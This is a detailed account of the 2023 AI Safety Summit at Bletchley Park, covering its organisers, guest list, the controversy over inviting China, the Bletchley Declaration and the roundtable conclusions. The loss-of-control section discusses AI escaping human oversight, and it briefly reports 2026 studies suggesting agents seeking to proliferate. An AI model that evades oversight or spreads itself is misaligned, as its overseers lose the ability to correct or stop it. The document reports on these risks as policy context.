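# The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023: Proceedings and Attendees

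## Preparations and the guest list, June to October 2023

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in Milton Keynes on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety. Ministers, company executives, academics and a smaller number of campaigners took part. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union published the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the technology's risks and opportunities. Reporters could not enter the roundtables, so accounts of what was said there come from official summaries and from participants who spoke afterwards. The lead ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, spent £27.7 million on the event in the 2023/24 financial year, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information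 request.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

The news site DIGIT reported that public interest in AI surged and the debate on regulation sharpened after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The paid version soon ran on a newer model, GPT-4. One witness told UK Parliament that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million, and that OpenAI and others would release new models in 2024. The witness attributed the summit's timing to these expected releases, saying that AI had reached an "inflection point" and governments needed to meet before the next models arrived.

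In May 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Soon afterwards dozens of experts warned publicly that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day he met President Biden in Washington. In the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, officials promised an autumn meeting to agree safety measures for the most significant risks. They argued for Britain as host, saying that it ranked third in AI behind the US and China and that leaving the EU let it act faster. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies' models the summit would discuss, backed it from the first day. The announcement described work among "likeminded allies and companies", but the government later invited China.

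The UK government announced the venue on 24 August. British codebreakers, including Alan Turing, worked on the German Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the site is arguably one of the birthplaces of computing. The government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* linked the site to AI through two other wartime codebreakers, Jack Good and Donald Michie, who later wrote extensively about AI. The site is small and needed temporary structures to house the attendees, according to Bletchley Park (2023).

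### Scope and objectives

Britain limited the summit largely to what it called frontier AI. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model that met this definition in 2023 would therefore stop meeting it once better models appeared. The summit's scope also allowed for some "narrow" systems, meaning AI for a single task, that might have dangerous capabilities.

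Within that scope, the officials chose two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as someone using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. The officials left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and to international work already under way at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. They wrote that this was "not to minimise" those harms, but campaigners soon accused them of something close to minimising them.

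On 4 September the UK government published five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of why they call for action;
- a process for carrying international collaboration forward, including support for national and international frameworks;
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
- possible joint research on AI safety, such as the evaluation of models' capabilities and new standards for governance;
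- a demonstration that safe development will let people use AI for good around the world.

None of the summit's five objectives committed anyone to legislate. A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) made the first two more concrete in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He proposed an international statement on the nature of the risks and a global expert panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to publish a report on the state of AI science.

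### The organisers

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran the formal preparations through her department. Sunak also appointed two personal representatives to negotiate with countries and companies. Computer Weekly's *Bletchley Park to host UK government AI safety summit* (2023) identifies them as Matt Clifford, co-founder of the investment firm Entrepreneur First, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat.

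Technical expertise came from a separate team, which the government had created with an initial £100 million and modelled on its pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor in technology companies (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). By October it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and had a research team to evaluate risks in the most advanced models. On 26 October Sunak announced that Britain would establish an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models, and the institute grew out of the taskforce.

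Clifford told Jordan Schneider in the ChinaTalk interview *Matt Clifford* that he worked on the summit for ten weeks, followed by a two-week handover. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* counted the ten weeks from the summit's announcement, but the summit was announced in June. Ten weeks fits the August announcement of the date and venue.

Clifford spent part of the time visiting Beijing, where he found himself "pushing on an open door". Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI presented their own view of the risks, which included AI systems replicating themselves and helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Clifford thought the list was very close to what one would read on a Western AI safety forum. Schneider, who thought the Chinese discussion stemmed from the Western one, was less surprised. Clifford did not claim to know how much of the similarity came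 from borrowing.

Clifford described two layers of diplomacy: a truly global one, which the organisers expected to be thin, and one among Western states, which he thought was "quite thick and getting thicker". Schneider objected that Bletchley had been the easy case, because governments can agree that a technology matters without accepting any limit on it. Clifford thought this was fair, but he defended the thin layer on grounds of timing. He argued that China had a reason to talk in late 2023 because it felt far behind and American controls on chip exports seemed to be working. A few months later he was unsure that even a thin agreement would have been possible. This is an organiser's reading of Chinese motives, without a Chinese official's account to compare it with, but it explains why he valued getting something in writing that autumn.

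### The list of 31 October

For most of October the government would not say who was coming. Byline Times (2023) complained that campaigners and reporters had asked for the list without success; the department replied that it was normal not to confirm attendees so far in advance. Labour's shadow technology minister, Alex Davies-Jones, told PoliticsHome that the opposition was also "in the dark". The day before the summit opened, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed 120 bodies, besides the host, as confirmed attendees.

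| Group | Number | Members include |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Alan Turing Institute, Ada Lovelace Institute, Chinese Academy of Sciences, RAND Corporation, Mila, Stanford University |
| Governments other than the UK | 27 | United States, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba, Tencent, xAI |
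| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, UNESCO, European Commission, OECD, Council of Europe |

Besides China's government, the guest list included two Chinese academic and civil society bodies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent. Clifford said that Beijing had been keen for its academics and some of its companies to attend. The list included three governments from Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and only one from Latin America (Brazil).

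Organisations concerned with extreme risks from AI were well represented for such a small field. They included the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which funds such work. Apollo Research and Conjecture, which also work on AI safety, were listed under industry. The guest list also included critics of that outlook, such as the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Mozilla Foundation, but no trade unions.

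UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* reported that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States and that 34 were technology companies, 18 of them large established firms and 16 start-ups or growing companies. Clifford had earlier written in a post, reported in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, that only companies "building the most powerful models" would come, and that the purpose was to scrutinise them, not to "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. The final list was broader and included the cybersecurity company Darktrace, the defence technology company Helsing and the trade association techUK.

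Organisers planned for around 100 participants, while the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives approximately 150 representatives over the two days. One person from each listed body would already have exceeded the planned number, and some delegations brought several senior people. The higher figure also includes those at the second day's smaller core meeting, which had a different set of participants.

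### Who came and who stayed away

The official list named institutions but not individuals. In an answer in January 2024, the minister Saqib Bhatti was still promising a more detailed version "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2024). Evidence of who attended therefore has to come from other accounts, and some of those written before the event were wrong.

Eleven days before the opening, Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Biden, the German Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau would not attend. Emmanuel Macron of France and Fumio Kishida of Japan had yet to decide. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader apart from Sunak who had signed up. Because of the war in Gaza, Israel's Benjamin Netanyahu was unlikely to come, and it was uncertain whether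 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, would.

Von der Leyen did attend, and The National's *The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park* (2023) has a photograph of her there with Sunak. Meloni, US Vice President Kamala Harris, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Elon Musk also attended, according to FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit*, an account by a volunteer at the event. The volunteer looked after the Australian delegation, which included the deputy prime minister and the minister for industry and science. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) also names Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services and Brad Smith of Microsoft as attendees. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology.

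*The AI Safety Summit*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that Biden, Macron and Scholz were absent. The evidence that Trudeau stayed away is weaker. On the morning the summit opened, Landi (2023), in *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?*, called his attendance unlikely. Downing Street denied that world leaders were snubbing the summit, according to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* (2023). Bloomberg's sources said that every invited nation was sending senior people, which matters more for negotiating a text than for publicity. But Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the summit was about "Sunak appearing as a world leader", and by that standard the absences mattered.

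### The invitation to China

The invitation to China came amid several security rows with Beijing. The Independent listed them when it reported the decision, including the recent arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. The government's formal position, in a written answer to UK Parliament (2023) on 17 October, was that it would protect British institutions, align with partners and engage with China where the national interest called for it.

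Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to withdraw the invitation to China. According to Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, she argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and that nobody reasonable would expect China to keep to what the summit agreed. She also argued that the invitations should have been guided by the same concerns that had led Britain to decide to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network over the next few years. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the policy "smells of appeasement". Bob Seely, another Conservative critic of Beijing, disagreed. He saw a risk that China would watch what others did and then go its own way, but thought it wrong to exclude China before discussions had begun.

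Sunak replied on 26 October that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Clifford argued that an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible if China were not invited. The organisers still planned to keep Chinese officials out of the second day's talks among like-minded countries.

Even then attendance was uncertain. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported that Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, had confirmed China's acceptance but said ministers would "wait and see who actually turns up". The US had just tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips, and Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) suggested that China was keeping open the option of a late withdrawal for that reason. China attended and joined the Bletchley Declaration.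 In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, Sunak said that those who had opposed the invitation, and those who had thought agreement with China impossible, "were wrong". China's agreement is stronger evidence against the second group than against Truss, who doubted whether China would keep its promises, since a non-binding declaration hardly tests that.

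### Present harms and absent unions

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (a federation of 48 British unions) organised the letter, and Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced it on their behalf in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories objected to an agenda built around remote existential risks, and to the influence of the companies whose systems were supposed to pose those risks. They cited already familiar harms, including dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* noted that the signatories included people who had advised the government,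 such as Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of its AI Council.

A second protest came from seven organisations and five individuals who attended the summit. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), they asked governments to enforce existing laws first and then to add binding rules on independent testing, redress and liability. The group included Alondra Nelson, Deborah Raji, Marietje Schaake and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, so the protest drew people concerned about future risks as well as present ones. Some critics also distrusted the term "frontier AI". Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* pointed out that it echoed the name of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on the guest list. British officials had acknowledged that their definition drew on both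 corporate and civil society usage.

The government replied that other forums already dealt with the wider harms, and that it had listened to far more people than Bletchley Park could hold. The summary of preparatory work in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes 24 events, with partners that included the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, and reports that participants raised deepfakes, bias and job losses alongside the frontier risks. It is hard to tell how much influence these events had. According to Bloomberg, negotiators hoped to settle the wording of the communiqué by 25 October, the day of the Royal Society workshop.

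The guest list only partly supports the charge that companies dominated, though the critics were right about unions. Academic and civil society bodies outnumbered industry by 46 to 40, but many of those 46 were universities and research institutes, which do not represent workers or people subject to automated decisions.

Sunak and the protesters disagreed about what governments needed to know before they could act. Both said that AI companies should not mark their own homework. Sunak wanted to build a state testing body before legislating, asking "how can we write laws" for something nobody yet fully understood. The protesters answered that a decade of evidence on existing systems already justified mandatory testing and transparency. The government's own risk paper, which LBC quoted, offered some support to both sides. It stated that many experts thought an existential threat very unlikely,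 but that there was too little evidence to rule one out.

Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, and others told Computer Weekly that they wanted trade unions to be more involved at future summits.

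## The first day: the opening session and the eight roundtables

Delegates passed through security at Bletchley Park between seven and eight in the morning on 1 November, but the programme did not begin until 10:30. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired one of the roundtables, thought the long wait over coffee may have helped the summit by getting ministers, executives, academics and campaigners talking to one another. The schedule the UK government published in October listed a plenary session, four roundtables on risks, four more in the afternoon on how to address them, and a closing panel on AI in education.

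### The opening session

Donelan, in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". She said the newest systems could speed up science and free people from tedious work, but could also concentrate unaccountable power or help people who want to threaten public safety. She acknowledged that people in the room disagreed about whether, how and when such risks would occur. She justified discussing the more contentious risks by quoting the codebreaker Jack Good, who thought it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. But Margetts (2023), in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, found it jarring to hear speakers repeat in the plenary that science fiction had become science fact.

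Donelan's example of success was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Governments agreed on it within two years of the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The comparison overstated the summit's ambition, since that treaty set binding limits and the officials at Bletchley did not try to agree on any. Donelan's emphasis had been different the evening before, when she told technology executives at a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities, according to TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023).

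King Charles had recorded a video message before leaving for a state visit to Kenya. *King warns of urgent need to ‘combat significant risks of powerful AI’* (Elston, 2023) quotes him as saying that many great thinkers ranked AI with electricity, the splitting of the atom and even the harnessing of fire. He asked countries to address AI's risks with urgency and unity, and to protect privacy, livelihoods and democracy. But Schaake recalled that participants barely mentioned job losses at the summit.

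### The Bletchley Declaration

Negotiators had settled the text of the Bletchley Declaration in advance, and the British government published it that morning, before any roundtable had met. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It says the developers of these models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The signatories agree to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to make policies in response, which may differ by country, and to support an international research network.

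The signatories also said that bias, privacy and fairness needed urgent attention, although the summit's official scope had largely left these issues to other forums. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, told TIME that the organisers seemed to have widened the discussion late in the process to include nearer-term risks. She welcomed this but still thought industry had captured the conversation.

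Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* that the non-binding Declaration would have no real impact on how countries regulate AI. She found more substance in the EU's planned AI Act, President Biden's executive order of 30 October and the G7's new code of conduct for AI. Her comparison is fair on regulation, but China was not a party to any of the three. UKTN called the Declaration a symbolic first step but thought it notable that both the US and China had signed.

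The 28 countries that joined the Declaration with the EU differ slightly from the 28 governments on the UK government's attendee list, counting the host. Chile joined the Declaration but is not on the list. New Zealand is on the list but joined the Declaration only on 23 October 2024, according to the official page as updated on 13 February 2025. It is unclear whether New Zealand sent anyone to Bletchley. *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), an article for the state-owned China Daily, cited the British technology department as saying that every nation present had signed, but counted only 27 countries.

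### China, the United States and the taskforce

Speakers in the plenary included representatives of India, Nigeria, South Korea and the EU. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice minister, said countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to an official translation reported by Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters. He also called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available to the public on open-source terms. Gale and Xing add that he presented the AI governance initiative Beijing had launched in October and asked for the Global South to have more say. His demand for equal rights may also have been a complaint about the new American controls on chip exports, but he named no country in the reported remarks.

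Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, then welcomed the new British AI Safety Institute and surprised part of the audience by announcing that the United States would create its own. The American institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and provide environments for evaluating known and emerging risks. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) also lists standards for authenticating AI-generated content. Raimondo promised a formal partnership with the British institute and a consortium with universities, companies and non-profits. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* quotes a remark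 that is not in her prepared text, in which she told the audience that she would "almost certainly" be calling on many of them to join the consortium.

This mattered to the hosts because Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety. A British institute that tested new models on everyone's behalf would have supported that ambition. But many of the leading developers were American, and with its own institute the United States would not have to depend on Britain to test their models. The United States also had more leverage, because Biden's order required developers of systems that pose serious risks to share their safety test results with the federal government, while Britain relied on access that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised voluntarily in June.

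Schaake wondered why the two governments did not work together globally, and supposed that "they each want their own institute". The British Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, denied to TIME that the Americans had overshadowed the summit, saying it was about sharing, not hoarding. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, suggested in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that a smaller country's initiative had pushed a superpower into acting. The timing of the American announcements fits both his view and a wish to upstage the hosts equally well.

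Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US Embassy in London that afternoon. It surprised some British officials, according to DW, and her meetings with summit attendees led some of them to leave Bletchley early. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could threaten humanity's existence. She did not criticise Sunak's summit, but she defined AI safety more broadly than he had, arguing that it must cover the "full spectrum" of risk. She asked whether the threat was not existential for an older man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. She also announced that ten philanthropies had committed $200 million to AI in the public interest and that 30 countries had joined an American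 commitment on the responsible military use of AI.

Back in the plenary, the Frontier AI Taskforce was last on the programme. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the computing power behind advanced AI had grown 10-million-fold in ten years, which amounts to doubling about every five months. He compared AI with medicines and nuclear power, which became subject to safety rules once they were powerful enough. He was personally worried that progress would outpace society's ability to protect itself, but Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that nobody in the room knew whether the next jumps in computing power would lead to new capabilities or harms. He also praised the new American institute.

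### Behind closed doors

Reporters saw little of what followed. UKTN's staff and journalists from around the world worked from a media centre in a separate building and were given a few brief interviews and off-the-record question sessions. Security staff or the police might challenge anyone who left without permission and a government chaperone. One prominent journalist compared the arrangement to an event run by the Chinese state.

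The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the official summaries of the roundtables. British officials discussed the points with each chair and published the summaries the same day, in the UK's role as summit host and not as statements of British policy. The summaries do not record who said what, and everyone may not have supported every conclusion. Margetts put each table at 35 delegates, so four tables would have held most of the people at the summit.

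| Session | Subject | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister |
| Morning | Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Morning | Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications and information minister |
| Morning | Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute |
| Afternoon | Developers | Michelle Donelan, UK technology secretary |
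| Afternoon | National policymakers | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| Afternoon | The international community | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| Afternoon | Scientists | Angela McLean, UK government chief scientific adviser |

### Misuse and unpredictable advances

The morning sessions were to include demonstrations by the taskforce's researchers. Champagne's group concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The group worried mostly about later models, which it expected to be more capable and easier for such attackers to obtain. It wanted governments to add to the companies' safeguards, above all through joint work on testing.

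Yi Zeng's group observed that current systems could do far more than many people had predicted a few years before. It expected further surprises as investment grew, partly because developers can connect a model to other software and tools in more combinations than anyone can check before release. The group wanted rigorous testing in secure conditions and did not accept potential benefits as a reason to skip or rush that testing. In his closing remarks, reported by ITPro, Yi Zeng said that every country should have something like an AI safety institute and that the institutes should form a network.

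His group also discussed open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. It saw benefits for transparency and research, but pointed out that developers cannot withdraw a dangerous model once they have released it this way. Yi said his generation of computer scientists had gained much from open-source operating systems such as Linux, but he doubted that the same approach could continue for large AI models. Wu had called for more open-source AI that morning, so the day's two most prominent Chinese speakers leaned in opposite directions. Meta, which had released its Llama 2 model free of charge, was closer to Wu's position.

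Other tables did not resolve the question. The scientists at McLean's table wanted to discuss open and closed release "not too heatedly" and thought the size of the model mattered. Finlay's group had open-source models on its agenda, but its published summary contains no conclusion about them. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told TIME that participants in her discussions largely agreed that they needed to get beyond a choice between open and closed, but differed on what the alternative should be. She thought the summit had too little time for the details.

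### Loss of control

Teo's group discussed whether very advanced AI could escape human oversight. It judged current systems relatively easy to control because they needed a person to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and had limited ability to act in the real world. The group expected future models to improve in all three respects. It also warned against assuming that a system with high cognitive abilities would make the same decisions as a person, since without adequate supervision it might consider actions its developers had neither anticipated nor intended.

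All three reasons described the technology of the time and no longer hold for the leading systems of late 2026. In February 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that agents able to work for long periods, with access to credentials and the internet, were reducing human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers*. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, cited studies suggesting adversarial behaviour by agents seeking to proliferate.

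The group concluded that existing models posed no existential risk. It was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But it found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems that were misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend), misused or poorly controlled.

Given this uncertainty, the group suggested that more substantive action might be suitable in the near term, including greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development or "potentially even a pause". No other roundtable summary includes this suggestion. The group said people could enjoy the benefits of existing AI while researchers worked on safety. It recognised that such a measure might need new incentives and would depend on governments' ability to stop bad actors from getting round it. Its firmer recommendations were to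 test models rigorously in secure environments, to study how loss of control could happen, and to decide which decisions society should never hand to an AI system.

The cautious wording fell well short of proposing a pause, but the idea was under discussion that day. Outside the gate, protesters from Pause AI demanded a temporary halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, told reporters that he disagreed with them because he saw no evidence that models of GPT-4's size presented significant catastrophic harms. But he expected models a thousand times larger within three or four years, and thought the industry would have to consider a pause very seriously at some point in the next five or so. He and Teo's group judged the models of 2023 in much the same way, but differed on whether to wait for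 more dangerous ones before considering restrictions.

Donelan's afternoon group recorded a related disagreement about how far, if at all, companies should aim to increase capabilities, and whether the increase was inevitable. Its members agreed only on the need to prepare for the risks.

### Present harms and the order of risks

Schaake's group concluded that known frontier AI already posed an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Teo's group saw no existential risk in current models, but it was referring to the survival of humanity, while Schaake's group was referring to the survival of institutions and rights. Harris also used "existential" in this broader sense in London that afternoon.

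Schaake's group differed in practice on what to do first. It wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and to use public procurement to show how to evaluate it. It asked for continuous evaluations that include effects on society and examine whole workflows as well as fixed sets of test questions. It also wanted a wide range of citizens, including young people, on government advisory boards.

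In her video, Schaake said that the programme had given a lot of room to present-day risks, and she hoped this would reassure campaigners who had feared it would not. She chaired the table on those risks, so she was better placed to judge that discussion than those at the other three tables.

Martin described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" that ran through much of the day. One camp feared extinction. Another, in which he placed Meta's delegation under its chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and its policy chief Nick Clegg, was far more relaxed about the dangers. He put himself in a middle group that regards AI as a series of separate, manageable security problems. He thought all three could accept some monitoring of existential risk, so the real dispute was over how to divide limited effort. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while flawed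 software let criminals steal data every day. The precedent shows that focusing on an unlikely disaster can divert attention from everyday harms, but it doesn't show how likely extinction from AI is.

### What developers and governments should do

Donelan chaired the table on responsible capability scaling, in which a developer sets risk thresholds and safeguards in advance and ties further increases in a model's capability to them. Her group said the companies had made significant progress on such policies but wanted better ones within "months, not years". It asked developers to strengthen their cybersecurity and share data on how people use their systems. It also wanted trusted outside bodies, such as the new British and American institutes, to supply standard benchmarks. The group concluded that governments would still need to set standards and regulate alongside company policies, which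 went further than Sunak, who was in no hurry to legislate.

Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, gave Computer Weekly a blunter account of the companies' part in the day. She said they admitted that they did not know exactly what their products were doing or whether their own precautions were good enough. She thought their presentations on safety policy sounded very nice but were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She also saw a tension between their wish for more time to test their models before regulation and their wish to release them because only ordinary users could test them properly. She left convinced of the need to regulate as fast as possible. Matt Clifford, one of the summit's organisers, confirmed that participants had asked the companies "tough questions".

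Finlay's table on national policy was more conciliatory. Her organisation, Partnership on AI, brings companies and civil society groups together. The table concluded that regulation and innovation can support each other, citing product safety laws and sandboxes, where regulators let firms try out new products under supervision. It wanted governments to share resources and build up their expertise. Donelan's group was already assigning benchmarks to the safety institutes, but Finlay's thought governments still had to work out what the institutes would do.

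### International bodies and scientists

Cuéllar's group set three priorities for the next 12 months: a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks, a coordinated approach to safety research and model evaluation, and partnerships to spread the benefits so that they narrow global inequalities. It expected the number of countries hosting frontier systems to grow rapidly. The group did not choose an organisation to lead this work and instead suggested a range of complementary forums. According to Margetts, this hid a real disagreement among delegates. They made separate cases for at least eight international bodies to take charge, including the UN, UNESCO and the OECD, and she warned that real cooperation would require choosing between them.

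The summary from McLean's group of scientists begins, "Current models are not the answer." They called for research into new designs that engineers make safe from the start, with off switches that nobody can remove. Teo's group had found the existing systems fairly easy to control, so the two groups differed at least in emphasis. The scientists thought companies should have to prove their products safe and researchers should design the tests. They also promised a list of open research questions, including some for social scientists.

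In the chairs' livestreamed reports at the end of the day, McLean said she had left inclusivity until last because it was the most important point. She wanted people in more countries, and speakers of more languages, to do the research and share the benefits, and she wanted governments to listen to the public instead of merely consulting it. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, told TIME that most of the civil society delegates came from the US and Britain, and that even those in the room could not see how governments and companies made the important decisions.

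## The second day: Sunak's leaders' session, the ministers' meetings and model testing

On 2 November the summit split into two meetings. Under the programme the UK government published in October, Sunak was to bring together a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met her counterparts from other countries. *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, describes the ministers' meeting as a single event over both days, with about 140 people and ministers from 28 countries. It treats Sunak's meeting, which became known as the leaders' session, as a separate summit of ten leaders.

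The National (2023) reported beforehand that Sunak would chair two sessions. The first, for governments and international bodies only, would cover priorities for the next five years. Companies, academics and civil society would join them for the second, which would cover what to do in the coming year, including state-backed testing of AI models before release. According to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was one of three civil society representatives present.

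Harris, von der Leyen and Guterres joined Sunak in person. The National also listed Italy, France, Germany and Australia as due to attend in person, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore as due to take part remotely. Kishida joined virtually, according to The Japan Times (2023), and South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol spoke by video from Seoul. The Japan Times also lists Trudeau as attending, contrary to reports before the summit. Canada was not on The National's list for the first session, and its published statement of support came from Champagne, the innovation minister, so it is unclear whether or how Trudeau took part.

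Yoon presented South Korea's Digital Bill of Rights, a charter based on freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity, and offered support for a new international organisation under the UN. He also warned that disinformation could undermine freedom and democracy, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023).

### The three roundtables

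On 3 November the UK government published summaries of three roundtables held on the second day. Two have the same title but different subjects.

| Chair | Published title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Dowden, Deputy Prime Minister | Priorities for international attention on AI over the next 5 years to 2028 | Priorities and choices for international collaboration |
| Michelle Donelan, technology secretary | Creating actions and next steps for future collaboration | Model capabilities, safety risks, and disinformation in elections |
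| James Cleverly, Foreign Secretary, with Donelan | Creating actions and next steps for future collaboration | Where AI already brings the greatest opportunities |

Dowden's roundtable covered almost the same subject as Sunak's first session. The official summary does not make clear whether the roundtable was part of the leaders' session or a separate discussion among ministers. Dowden's group talked mostly about opportunities. It wanted more spending on skills, both for the public and within governments, and thought people would need reassurance that AI was being used ethically before they could benefit from it.

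Donelan's group was more worried, concluding that frontier AI made disinformation easier to spread, more abundant and more realistic. Some ministers were concerned about the effect of deepfakes on elections, which many countries were due to hold the following year. The group thought the risk was already materialising and asked for rapid joint action by governments and industry, but the summary contains no specific measures. By the second day, ministers were treating misinformation as one of the most urgent items, although the organisers had largely left it to other forums in September.

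The summary from Cleverly and Donelan's table lists benefits, from detecting fraud and diagnosing cancer to managing floods and making food supply chains more efficient. It also mentions translation software. Komori Takuo, a Japanese parliamentary vice-minister, told the ministerial meeting about VoiceTra, a multilingual voice translation app, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Komori may have spoken at this table, but neither government's account confirms it.

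### The safety testing statement

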